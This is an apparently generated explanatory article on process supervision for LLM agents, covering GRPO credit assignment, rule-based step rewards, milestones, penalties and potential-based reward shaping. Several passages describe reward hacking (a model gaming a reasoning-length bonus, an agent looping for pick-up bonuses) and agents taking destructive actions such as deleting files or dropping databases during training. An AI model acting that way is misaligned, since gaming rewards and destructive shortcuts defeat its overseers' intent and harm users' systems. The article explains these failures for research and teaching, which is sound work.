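# Process supervision for LLM agents: hand-written rules, expert imitation and learned step rewards compared

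## Why agents need feedback on intermediate steps

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts in an environment over several turns, for example by calling software tools or clicking through a website. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. The score is usually an outcome reward, a single number given at the end for success or failure. Process supervision is any training signal about the intermediate steps.

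The longer the task, the harder it is to judge any one step from a single score at the end. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training methods distribute credit, puts a typical attempt at 5 to 20 turns in household and shopping simulators and 20 to more than 100 on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software projects.

### A mug, a microwave and a cabinet

Much of the research uses ALFWorld, a text simulator of household chores that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built on an existing 3D simulator. It has six types of task, with 3,553 tasks for training and 134 for testing in rooms that never appear in training. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) gives the example "heat mug and put it in cabinet". The agent types commands such as "go to shelf 1" and the simulator prints a short reply. To learn what a drawer holds, the agent has to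 go to it and open it. If a command fails, the simulator prints "Nothing happens" without giving a reason.

Choudhury allows at most 30 actions per task. Other papers allow more, such as 50 in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026), so success rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

Two other test beds, WebShop and search question answering, recur in this literature. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products. The agent searches, opens product pages and buys one item, then receives a reward between 0 and 1 for how well the purchase matches a written request. In the version of search question answering used in *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the agent sends queries to a search engine, reads the returned passages, and earns a reward only if its final answer exactly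 matches the reference.

A turn, or step, is the agent's complete response, including its reasoning and command, followed by the simulator's reply. The state is everything the agent has read and written so far. A trajectory, or rollout, is the full record of one attempt. The policy is the model, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. In the mug task, the outcome reward is 1 if the hot mug ends up in the cabinet and 0 otherwise.

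The value of a state is the reward the agent can expect if it continues from there with its current policy. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value is the agent's chance of success. The Q-value of an action is the reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows the policy. The advantage is the Q-value minus the state's value, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Suppose the agent is at the microwave with the mug in hand and succeeds from there 60 times in 100, so the state's value is 0.60. If its chance of success after heating the mug is 0.85, then heating has a Q-value of 0.85 and an advantage of 0.25.

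In symbols, write $s_t$ for the state at turn $t$, $a_t$ for the action, $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the policy, $\tau$ for the trajectory and $R(\tau)$ for the outcome reward. Then

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(\tau) \mid s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(\tau) \mid s,a], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Choudhury gives a more general version with intermediate rewards and discounting, which reduces to these formulas when the only reward comes at the end and is undiscounted. Training raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers that of actions with negative advantage, so the result depends on how well a method estimates $A$.

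### Equal credit, worked by hand

The most common estimate for agents comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a mathematics model. Older methods train a second model to predict values. GRPO avoids that cost by sampling a group of $G$ rollouts of the same task and comparing them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

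Every token the agent wrote in rollout $i$, in every turn, receives this same $A_i$.

Suppose an agent produces four rollouts of the mug task. Rollout A succeeds. Rollout B heats the mug, sets it down on the countertop and uses up its remaining actions elsewhere. Rollouts C and D never find a mug. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25, so the deviations are 0.75 for A and −0.25 for the others. The squared deviations sum to 0.75. Dividing by $G-1=3$ gives a variance of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.5 for A and −0.5 for B, C and D. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this version of the formula. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages are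 0.75 and −0.25. These are more convenient here because they are on the same scale as a success probability.

Suppose the agent in rollout A washed the mug before heating it, though the task didn't require this. The success probabilities below are invented to show how a perfect estimate of the advantage would compare with GRPO's.

| Turn | Action in rollout A | Chance of success, before → after | True advantage | GRPO (undivided) |
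|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to shelf 1 (a mug is there) | 0.25 → 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| 2 | Take the mug | 0.50 → 0.55 | +0.05 | +0.75 |
| 3 | Go to the sink | 0.55 → 0.50 | −0.05 | +0.75 |
| 4 | Wash the mug | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0 | +0.75 |
| 5 | Go to the microwave | 0.50 → 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.75 |
| 6 | Heat the mug | 0.60 → 0.85 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| 7 | Go to the open cabinet | 0.85 → 0.95 | +0.10 | +0.75 |
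| 8 | Put the mug in | 0.95 → 1.00 | +0.05 | +0.75 |

Washing the mug receives the same reward as heating it. In rollout B, meanwhile, heating the mug receives −0.25 because that attempt went wrong later. *ProAS* (2026) calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment".

The true advantages in the table add up to 0.75, which is the change in the chance of success over the whole rollout, from 0.25 to 1. Jung and colleagues show that when actions have deterministic effects and no reward arrives before the end, the advantage of a stretch of turns equals the change in the chance of success across it (counting the simulator's hidden contents as part of the state). So GRPO has a reasonable estimate of the advantage of the whole attempt, but it assigns that full amount to each of the eight turns.

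Enough rollouts largely remove the error. Agents wash mugs about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, so the updates that make washing more likely and less likely cancel, while heating is more common in successful attempts. But the updates are noisy, so training needs many more rollouts, though how many more is uncertain. Zhang suggests that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one, but cautions later in the same survey that the number of turns alone does not determine the noise.

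A second problem remains even with more careful averaging. If all rollouts in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, as Zhong and colleagues point out. An agent that solves a task once in twenty attempts will fail all eight rollouts in a group about 66% of the time ($0.95^8$). Some of those failures may have come within one action of the goal.

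### How often the credit is wrong

The mug rollouts are made up, but Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label real ones for *AgentProcessBench*. The experts marked 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories as correct, neutral or wrong. The tasks covered question answering, web research, function calls and customer-service conversations. In successful trajectories, 3.8% to 14.0% of steps were wrong, depending on the set of tasks. In failed trajectories, 25.5% to 64.3% of steps were correct.

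By this count, equal credit therefore does most of its harm in failed trajectories. An agent that fails a function-calling task has typically taken more correct steps than wrong ones, and GRPO penalizes every step. Once an agent makes a mistake, the annotators also mark later steps that depend on it as wrong, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated, so the correct steps in failed trajectories are those the mistake did not affect. The labels record only whether a step helped or hurt, not by how much, so they cannot be used to measure how far off GRPO's numbers are.

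Still, outcome rewards alone can train useful agents. Jin and colleagues deliberately left out process rewards and improved on retrieval-based baselines by 41% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% with a 3-billion-parameter one. Their agents need only a handful of searches per question, so giving every step equal credit is less of a problem than it would be in longer tasks. To be worth adding, process supervision must produce better agents, or equally good ones with less training experience, by enough to justify an extra signal that may itself be wrong.

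### Origins in mathematics

Research on process supervision for language models began with written solutions to mathematics problems. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first broad comparison, on grade-school word problems. For final answers the kind of feedback hardly mattered: without reward models, error rates were 23.5% with outcome feedback and 22.3% for models that imitated human solutions. The reasoning was another matter. Among problems with a correct final answer, models trained only on final answers still made a reasoning mistake in at least 12.4% of cases, against 3.8% for a model trained with step feedback. (The raters disagreed a good deal, and the ranges around these two figures overlap.)

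In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and far more labels, with 800,000 human judgements of single steps. They trained a process reward model (PRM), which scores individual steps, on these labels and used it to pick the best of many sampled solutions. The PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent exam questions from outside the training data, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on outcomes. Because the two models had learned from different data, the researchers repeated the comparison at a smaller scale with identical solutions, and training on step labels again gave better results.

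Lightman and colleagues used their PRM to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. An agent's steps differ from lines of mathematics in ways that make both choosing and training harder.

### What is different about agents

A model can notice a wrong line of algebra and correct it in a later line, so the mistake does no lasting harm. Fan and colleagues contrast this with tool use, where an agent may have emailed the wrong person or deleted a file that someone needed. WebShop has a mild version of this problem, since clicking "Buy" ends the attempt, whatever is in the basket. Feedback on an agent's steps has to treat actions that can't be undone very differently from ordinary mistakes, and ideally it arrives before the action runs.

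An agent also sees only part of its environment. Opening an empty drawer while looking for a mug makes no visible progress, but it may have been the best choice available. Zhang separates decision errors, where the agent had the information and chose badly, from information gaps that no action could have closed and from sensible exploration that found nothing. Most existing methods do not make this distinction. Fan and colleagues added their neutral label partly so that trial and error would not count as failure. Hidden contents also make the next state hard to predict. A program searching for a mathematical solution can list possible next lines and compare them, but Choudhury notes that an agent's future states cannot be listed in advance.

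Finally, few steps can be checked in isolation. Code that crashes is an exception, but the quality of a search query depends on what the search engine returns, and sometimes on what the agent does with the results several turns later. Even a step with a visible result can be partly right and partly wrong. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent told to remove a song from every playlist. It had already seen the song in two playlists, but its code kept only one playlist per song. In that turn, the agent deleted the song from the first playlist but lost track of the second.

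### Where step signals come from and where they enter

Step signals have three main sources. The first is hand-written rules, such as a bonus of 0.1 when the agent first picks up a mug. Rules take little compute and are easy to inspect, but their author must know beforehand what progress looks like. The second is expert demonstrations, which are useful when people can do a task more easily than they can describe it. Yao and colleagues, for example, collected over 1,600 human demonstrations for WebShop. But demonstrations cover only the situations the experts got into, and a capable shopper rarely shows how to recover from a bad search. The third is a learned scorer, which can be a process reward model (PRM) trained for the purpose, for instance on the outcomes of the agent's own rollouts, or a general language model instructed to judge each turn. A learned scorer can score situations that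 nobody anticipated, although those scores can be wrong.

Whatever the source, the signal can enter at four points:

- As added reward. The 0.1 for the mug joins the outcome reward before the method computes advantages. This is simple, but a careless bonus can change which policy is best.

- As a weight on the advantage. The rewards stay as they are and the method adjusts credit turn by turn. Jung and colleagues have a language model propose an important stretch of a successful rollout, restore the simulator to the moments before and after it, and let the agent play on several times from each. They add the difference in success rates to GRPO's advantage if it is positive. In the table above, turns 5 and 6 raise the chance of success by 0.35, so at full strength heating the mug would earn 1.10 and washing it would stay at 0.75. Their average results beat GRPO's by 9.91% and 7.12% in relative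 terms for two small models, in simulators that permit this kind of rewinding.

- As a training target. In behaviour cloning the model learns to reproduce the expert's action in each state. A scorer can supply targets too: in one of their methods, Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 candidates for each reasoning step, kept the one with the highest score, and trained the model on the resulting solutions.

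- As a way of choosing among samples. The agent drafts several actions, a scorer ranks them, and only the top one runs. Choudhury does this with 16 candidates per turn. The policy itself does not change. In mathematics one can write a hundred full solutions and throw away ninety-nine, but an agent in a live shop cannot buy a hundred products to find out which purchase was right, so the choice has to come before the action.

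The source of a step signal and the point where it is applied are mostly separate choices. A hand-written rule can add reward or filter samples, and a learned score can be used in any of the four ways. Papers that propose a new step signal often change both the source and the point of use, usually along with the base model or the number of rollouts. A gain over GRPO in such a paper is therefore evidence for all the changes together, and only a more controlled comparison can show whether the rule, the expert or the scorer caused it.

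## Step rewards from hand-written rules

A hand-written rule is a small program that looks at one turn and returns a number. Its author decides what to check, how many points the check is worth, and which of the agent's tokens receive them. The 0.1 bonus for first picking up a mug is one such rule. Another might subtract 0.1 whenever the agent repeats a command that has just produced "Nothing happens". (If the bonus were not limited to the first time, the agent could earn points forever by putting the mug down and picking it up again.) The step reward at turn $t$ is then

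$$r_t = \sum_j w_j \, c_j(s_t, a_t, o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the simulator's reply, $c_j$ is the result of check $j$, usually 0 or 1, and $w_j$ is the number of points, positive for a bonus and negative for a penalty.

Some checks can run before the action does. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, use rules that depend only on the action and the state before it, such as whether the agent is about to overwrite a file it has never read. Such a check could also block the action. Checks on search results can run only after the search returns them.

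Designers can easily overlook which tokens receive the points for a step. If they add the points to the outcome reward, GRPO spreads the bonus for picking up a mug over the whole rollout, including the turn in which the agent washes it. The alternative is to give the points only to the turn in which the agent picks up the mug.

### Valid calls and correct calls

The simplest rules check whether an action is correctly formatted. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) train agents to operate phones and subtract 1 from the reward for invalid syntax, because software can't execute a command it can't parse. A well-formed call can still be wrong, so many reward designs for tool use also compare the call with a reference.

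Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, give 1 point for correct format and between −3 and 3 for content. Their program counts matches $m$ in the tool's name, the parameter names and the parameter values, and rescales the count by its maximum:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{m}{m_{\max}} - 3.$$

Suppose the reference call is to a weather tool for Paris in Celsius, and the agent makes the same call but in Fahrenheit. The agent gets 1 point for the tool, 1 for the parameter names and 1 out of 2 for the values. These 3 points out of 4 give a content score of 1.5 and a total of 2.5. An all-or-nothing rule would score this call the same as a call to the wrong tool. *MATCH* (2026) lists other designs in use, including all-or-nothing scoring, scoring whose strictness changes during training, and penalties for too many calls.

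A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward scored 58.38% on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. The same model scored 41.97% before training and 36.53% when given supervised training on the same 4,000 examples instead. On the benchmark's multi-turn tasks, the rewarded model scored only 18.12%, and two smaller models from the same family scored below 4%, possibly because Qian and colleagues split longer interactions into single steps and supply the earlier dialogue from the dataset, so the agent gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

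They also tried adding up to 1 point for longer reasoning. The models did write more, but the smallest one's accuracy fell from 46.20% to 33.23%, and its score for recognizing that none of the available tools fits the request fell from 56.44% to 4.52%. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters was barely affected. The smallest model's decline is an example of reward hacking, where training raises the measured reward without making the agent better at the task. A bonus for every tool call can cause the same problem. *ToolVision* (2026), on models that use image tools, describes a more careful bonus, which compares attempts with and without tools before training and rewards successful tool use only on the questions where tools helped.

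### Finding the right evidence

For a search agent, the natural check is whether the retrieved passages contain the information needed to answer the question. *LongRLVR* (2026) studies long-document reading rather than agents, but its argument also applies to search: with outcome rewards alone, the learning signal for selecting evidence shrinks as the task becomes more complex. Adding a reward for extracting the right evidence improved results across several models and benchmarks.

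Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, reward each search for new information and penalize repetition. For each of $n$ reference documents, their program records the closest match found so far, $m_i$, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on shared words. If the best match in the current search is $c_i$, the step reward is

$$r_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(c_i - m_i, 0) \;-\; \frac{\text{documents already seen}}{\text{documents retrieved}}.$$

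For a question that needs two documents, the first search might return three passages, with a best match of 0.8 to document 1 and 0.1 to document 2, and earn 0.45. The second search finds document 2 with a match of 0.7, but one of its three passages is a repeat. It earns 0.30 for the new information and loses 0.33 for the repeat, so its net reward is slightly negative even though the agent needed it. Only the reward for the final answer makes the second search worthwhile.

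For a 3-billion-parameter model, the information reward produced most of the improvement. Adding only this reward to the answer reward raised exact-match accuracy on the MuSiQue dataset from 9.0% to 16.9%, while adding only the repetition penalty gave 8.3%. The full method improved a 7-billion-parameter model less, from 19.8% to 21.6%. Wang and colleagues also reward queries that resemble reference keywords. This keyword reward sped up learning, but using it without the step rewards could lead to incoherent output. Removing the keyword reward from the larger model's training improved results on two of four test sets and worsened them on the other two.

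### Giving the reward to the right turn

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, ran a cleaner test of which steps should receive points. Their 7-billion-parameter agent answers trivia questions in exactly two turns, searching Wikipedia in the first and answering in the second. The rules give 0.2 points for a search call that runs, 0.5 if the results contain the answer and up to 0.2 for correct format. An exactly correct answer earns 1 point.

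The experiments compare three versions of GRPO. The first leaves out the two search rewards. The second sums all the rewards into one total for the rollout. The third computes one advantage, $A^I$, from the search rewards and another, $A^O$, from the outcome. It uses $A^I + \alpha A^O$ for the search turn, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and only $A^O$ for the answer turn.

| Training | Search call runs (max. 0.2) | Answer in results (max. 0.5) | Exact match (max. 1) |
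|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0.047 |
| Outcome only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All points in one total | 0.200 | 0.372 | 0.335 |
| Points given per turn | 0.200 | 0.393 | 0.501 |

The last two rows use the same rules but assign credit to different tokens. Answers improved a lot and searches only a little. A likely reason is that, with a single total reward, a wrong answer that follows a good search shares the 0.7 credit earned by the search.

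The outcome-only row is less informative because it comes from a failed training run. That agent ended up making no successful searches and scored lower than the untrained model. Outcome rewards did much better in the paper's larger comparison, which covers seven question-answering datasets and allows up to four turns. Outcome-only GRPO averaged 35.1% in that comparison, and adding intermediate rewards to the total gave 41.4%. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second model to predict values, the averages were 43.2% without intermediate rewards and 42.9% with them. Wang and colleagues' method averaged 37.3% in the same comparison, though its published recipe uses 19,000 training questions, compared with 170,000 for the original Search-R1.

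The number of rollouts needed by the per-turn version of GRPO also grows exponentially with the number of turns. To compare actions fairly, it needs $G$ alternatives from the same state at every turn but the last, or $G^{K-1}$ rollouts for $K$ turns. With 8 alternatives and 5 turns, that is 4,096 rollouts for one question. Li and Shi avoid this by attaching rule scores directly to the action's tokens and normalizing those scores separately from the outcome. On a set of file-handling tasks, combining the same scores into a single total doubled the number of episodes their agent needed.

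### Milestones on a phone screen

A milestone reward gives the agent credit for reaching intermediate points on the way to a goal. In Zheng and colleagues' method, a language model reads a successful rollout and writes a list of milestones, such as "Search button clicked". A fixed rule, rather than the language model, then scores each action by comparing its description with the next milestone, and gives a reward if the two texts are similar enough. The agent must reach the milestones in order, and when it discovers a better route, the language model revises the list. Because the rule compares texts and doesn't check the state of the phone, an action could earn a reward for matching the milestone's wording even if the agent took it in the wrong place.

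After a successful rollout, only the turns that hit a milestone earn a bonus. After a failed one, every turn receives the fraction of milestones the agent reached, and turns that hit a milestone also earn a bonus. An agent that reached three of four milestones before failing therefore earns 0.75 on every turn, including the useless ones. The fraction again gives every turn equal credit, but it separates near misses from attempts that made little progress. Removing it hurt results more than any other change Zheng and colleagues tried.

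On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in phone apps, a 7-billion-parameter agent solved 32.8% of tasks before training, 39.7% after training on outcomes and 44.0% after training with milestones. On the hardest tasks, the success rates were 14.3%, 9.5% and 19.0%. These percentages are consistent with three, two and four successes on 21 tasks, which is too few tasks to conclude much about long tasks. Training with milestones also helped in ALFWorld, by 2.3 percentage points with GRPO and by 8.6 with DAPO, a GRPO variant that replaces groups in which every rollout succeeded or every rollout failed.

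Zheng and colleagues also had people write fixed milestone lists. With these, the larger model scored 41.4% on AndroidWorld and 63.0% on a second benchmark, MobileMiniWob++, where it scored 61.1% with the adaptive lists. A smaller model scored 2 to 3 points higher on both benchmarks with the adaptive lists. Much of the benefit thus comes from having sensible milestones at all, and the language model mainly saves people the work of writing them.

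### Penalties, and why failed rollouts can still teach

Li and Shi argue that developers should use rules mainly to penalize bad actions. Li works at Pine AI, whose agents phone companies on customers' behalf. Such an agent can resolve a billing dispute by calling someone who asked not to be called, or by skipping a required identity check. An outcome reward cannot discourage this, because breaking the rule does not make the attempt fail and may even help it succeed. Claude Code, a coding agent, ran the experiments for Li and Shi's paper and wrote it under their direction.

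In their method, a forbidden action costs its own tokens $\lambda$ points, and an action that meets an obligation, such as reading a file before changing it, earns $\beta$. Their explanation of when such scores help starts from the fact that GRPO learns only from differences within a group. Let $O$ be the outcome reward of a rollout, $\Phi$ its total score from the rules and $R = O + \beta\Phi$ the combined reward. Across a group $G$,

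$$\text{Var}_G(R) = \text{Var}_G(O) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}_G(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\text{Cov}_G(O,\Phi).$$

If every rollout fails, $O$ is constant, so the first and last terms are zero and any learning has to come from the rules.

Suppose four rollouts all fail to fix a software bug. Rollout 1 runs the tests and scores $\Phi = 1$. Rollouts 2 and 3 do nothing the rules cover and score 0. Rollout 4 deletes a folder it shouldn't have touched and scores −1. The mean is 0 and, dividing by $G-1$ as before, the variance of $\Phi$ is 2/3. With $\beta = 0.3$, the variance of $R$ is $0.09 \times 2/3 = 0.06$ and its standard deviation is 0.245. The advantages are 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22, whereas outcome-only GRPO would give four zeros.

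The weight $\beta$ cancels out of this result. If it were 0.003, the differences between rollouts and the standard deviation would both shrink a hundredfold, so the advantages would stay the same. When every rollout in a group fails, standard GRPO therefore produces full-size advantages from even a tiny bonus or penalty.

The size of the penalty matters again once a rollout succeeds. If rollout 4 fixes the bug despite deleting the folder, the covariance becomes −1/3 and the variance of $R$ is $0.25 + 0.06 - 0.20 = 0.11$. The rewards are 0.3, 0, 0 and 0.7, so the destructive rollout has the highest advantage, which stays positive until $\beta$ exceeds 0.75. Applying the penalty only to the tokens of the deletion makes such a large weight unnecessary, because training can discourage the deletion while reinforcing the rest of the rollout.

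In Li and Shi's file-handling tasks, 65% of outcome-only training iterations provided no signal. Rule scores cut that share to 8%, while DAPO's resampling cut it only to 54% and generated 5.6 times as many episodes. However, variance in the rewards guarantees only that training will change the policy, not that it will improve it, since adding a random number to each reward would also supply variance.

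The most realistic test of the penalties used TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a real shell. Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with each method. With penalties, the model committed 0.66 violations per episode, such as deleting files or dropping a database, compared with 3.71 after outcome-only training. It also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so it wasn't avoiding violations by doing less. Success rates were 9.7% with penalties and 12.2% without, a difference well within the variation between runs. Because these rates are so low, the experiment can't show whether a capable agent would lose some of its successes by giving up shortcuts, which Li and Shi say should be tested next.

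### The inaction trap

An agent that does nothing breaks no rules. Li and Shi demonstrated the problem with a 30-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. They penalized steps that caused an error and gave no reward for finishing. In all three training runs, success collapsed to about zero. Adding a credit for good steps rescued only one run out of three. They call this the inaction trap and give four design rules for avoiding it:

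1. Penalize specific actions that a program can verify, never a lack of progress. The cheapest way to take no unproductive steps is to take no steps.

2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.

3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action, so that the agent learns what to do instead.

4. Make sure the agent sometimes produces the compliant action during training, and choose checks that are hard to game. Li and Shi add a few scripted demonstrations at the start.

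The variance formula shows why an outcome reward is not enough protection. When every rollout in a group fails, which is most likely on the hardest tasks, the outcome reward has no effect and the penalty is again the only training signal. The formula also shows why demonstrations are needed. If all rollouts break a rule equally often, they receive the same penalty and the agent learns nothing from it. In Li and Shi's customer-service and system-administration tasks, agents trained only on outcome rewards broke rules in nearly every episode, so demonstrations had to supply some compliant examples.

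An experiment on reward gaming compared a fixed rule with a copy of the agent's model that judged whether each action broke the rule. The model flagged every violation, but also about 6% of the actions that followed the rule. Agents trained on its judgments averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never completed the task, while those trained with the fixed rule averaged 0.38 violations and had a success rate of 0.33. The spread around 0.33 is consistent with one run that always succeeded and two that always failed, so the evidence that the fixed rule led to fewer violations is stronger than the evidence that it led to more success.

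### Are bad moves easier to detect than progress?

Li and Shi claim more broadly that real environments can reliably detect bad moves but rarely certify progress. Software repair supports this claim. Progress could be measured as the fraction of failing tests that the agent has fixed, but two-thirds of the 48 repair tasks they examined had only one failing test, which makes the fraction identical to the outcome. On the remaining tasks, a 30-billion-parameter model made 156 attempts without fixing any test. By contrast, editing code without testing it is common and easy to detect. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with rules about such habits ran tests far more often and repeated failed commands less, but still fixed essentially no bugs.

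Li and Shi's own work on proofs suggests the opposite, since in this domain it was the penalty for errors that caused the collapse. Lean reports how many goals remain after each step, so progress is as easy to check as error. A 4-billion-parameter model rewarded for each drop in that number reached 90% success in an average of 4.4 training iterations, compared with 7.0 for outcome rewards. Both versions ended at 100%. An early single run at larger scale had shown a 2.4-fold speed-up, but the result reversed when Li and Shi repeated it. They then ran each configuration five times.

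Customer service for an airline is the hardest case for the claim. Generic rules, such as confirming before making a change, made the agent avoid risky calls altogether. More specific rules, such as not modifying a basic-economy booking, removed the harm, but the agent's training reward rose to only 0.35, compared with 0.50 for outcome-only training. The agent still had difficulty working out which permitted change the customer wanted, and a program can't catch mistakes in that choice unless it can tell which change is right.

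The claim therefore holds for a narrower class of bad moves than Li and Shi suggest. Calling outside business hours is easy to detect because the prohibition is defined by the time of day. Penalties work well where a developer already has prohibitions like this and wants the agent to obey them, but they are not a general shortcut for dealing with mistakes of judgement.

### What rules cost

The knowledge behind a rule can take a lot of work to collect. Qian and colleagues need a correct tool call for every step. Wang and colleagues need reference documents and keywords for every sub-question, so they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, break down and enrich existing questions. They kept only the search queries that returned valid results from at least half of their search sources. *SpaceTools* (2025), on spatial reasoning with tools, describes a baseline that takes its reference calls from Claude,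 Anthropic's model, and rewards only exact matches. This rule is close to expert imitation and has the same weakness, because it scores a different but equally good call as a mistake.

Even a correct rule doesn't help if the agent never takes the action it rewards. Li and Shi built a task in which the agent must read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skips either step, the write appears to succeed but does nothing. They wrote a rule that credits reading the access file, but the agent never read it, even when the prompt explained the requirement. Every method based only on rewards scored zero. A single scripted demonstration then raised success to 100% on new examples of the task.

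Each new domain also needs new rules. Li and Shi found theirs by hand and leave automatic discovery as an open problem. For the file-handling tasks, they replaced all their specific rules with three general ones that use only error codes and labels marking whether a tool observes, changes, verifies or finishes something. The general rules worked almost as well. In the airline tasks, however, similar generic rules caused the agent's inaction, so a developer who reuses rules still has to check whether following them helps with the new task.

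## When an added step reward changes the best policy

Suppose a developer adds a 0.1 reward for picking up a mug but forgets to limit it to the first pick-up. The mug task allows 30 actions, so the agent can go to the shelf on turn 1, take the mug on turn 2, put it back on turn 3, take it again on turn 4, and so on. By turn 30 it has picked up the mug 15 times and earned 1.5. An agent that heats the mug and puts it in the cabinet in six turns earns only 1.1, made up of 1.0 for success and 0.1 for its single pick-up.

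The highest-scoring plan is to loop for bonuses and then finish the task. The agent needs four turns to finish from the shelf with the mug in hand, so it can loop until turn 26, collect 13 bonuses, and place the hot mug on turn 30 for a total of 2.3. Stopping the loop to finish gives up two bonuses, worth 0.2, so it raises the expected score only if the chance of success is above 0.2. On a harder task where the agent would succeed one time in ten, the best policy under this reward is to keep looping until the turns run out.

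Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot with the same problem. Its designers add a reward for getting the ball, and the accumulated reward for touching it outweighs the reward for scoring.

### Paying for the change in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which added rewards avoid this, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is a rough measure of how promising the state is. (Li and Shi use the same letter for something else, a rollout's total score from the rules.) Then pay the agent for the change in potential at each turn:

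$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that shrinks a reward for each turn it is delayed, and $\gamma = 1$ means no discounting. Adding $F_t$ to the existing rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever numbers the developer chose for $\Phi$. Any other change to the rewards, except rescaling the original reward, may make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment.

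The proof adds up $F_t$ over an attempt of $T$ turns:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each intermediate state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain in the sum. If the final state's potential is zero, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so every policy's expected total reward $J(\pi)$ falls by the same amount. *HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) proves this version for language-model agents with a fixed number of turns.

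The added reward shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so it preserves the whole ranking of policies, not only which one is best. The result therefore still holds if the model is too small to represent the optimal policy, or if training includes a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference policy.

In the mug task, let $\Phi$ be 0.1 while the agent holds the mug and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 1$. Picking up the mug adds 0.1 to the reward, and putting it down subtracts 0.1.

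| Behaviour | Total with a bonus per pick-up | Total with the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Finish in six turns | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Loop for 30 turns | 1.5 | 0 |
| Loop, then finish on turn 30 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The looping agent picks up the mug for the last time on turn 30, but that pick-up earns nothing because the attempt ends there with a potential of zero. The two ways of finishing earn the same total reward because the original reward doesn't penalize delay. A discount factor below 1 would favour the quick agent.

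### Final states and changing potentials

Müller and Kudenko (2026) point out in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that when attempts have limited length, the potential has to be zero in every state where an attempt can end. That includes states where the agent runs out of turns, which are easy to overlook. Suppose a WebShop agent starts at a potential of 0 and opens the page of a fairly good product, where the potential is 0.8. Buying the product would end the attempt with a reward of 0.7. If the developer resets the potential to zero after a purchase but not when turns run out, buying earns 0.7 in total and browsing until the limit earns 0.8. Yi and Song avoid this by making the potential depend on the turn number and setting it to zero on the last turn.

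Müller and Kudenko also keep the potential below 0.9 when the goal is worth 1, so that the step into the goal always gives a reward of at least 0.1. The theorem holds without this limit. But if the state just before the goal had a potential of 2, the final action would give a reward of −1, and an agent early in training could learn to avoid it.

Developers keep updating many scorers during training. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to changing potentials. The potentials cancel only if the number added when the agent enters a state is the same number subtracted when it leaves. Müller and Kudenko retrain their potential throughout training and recompute all stored rewards with the latest version.

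### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about which policy is best and doesn't guarantee how quickly training finds it or how the agent behaves in the meantime. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, in algorithms that learn Q-values, a learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no extra reward but starts with its Q-values set to the potential. A potential therefore works like an initial guess, which shortens training if it is good but has to be undone if it is bad.

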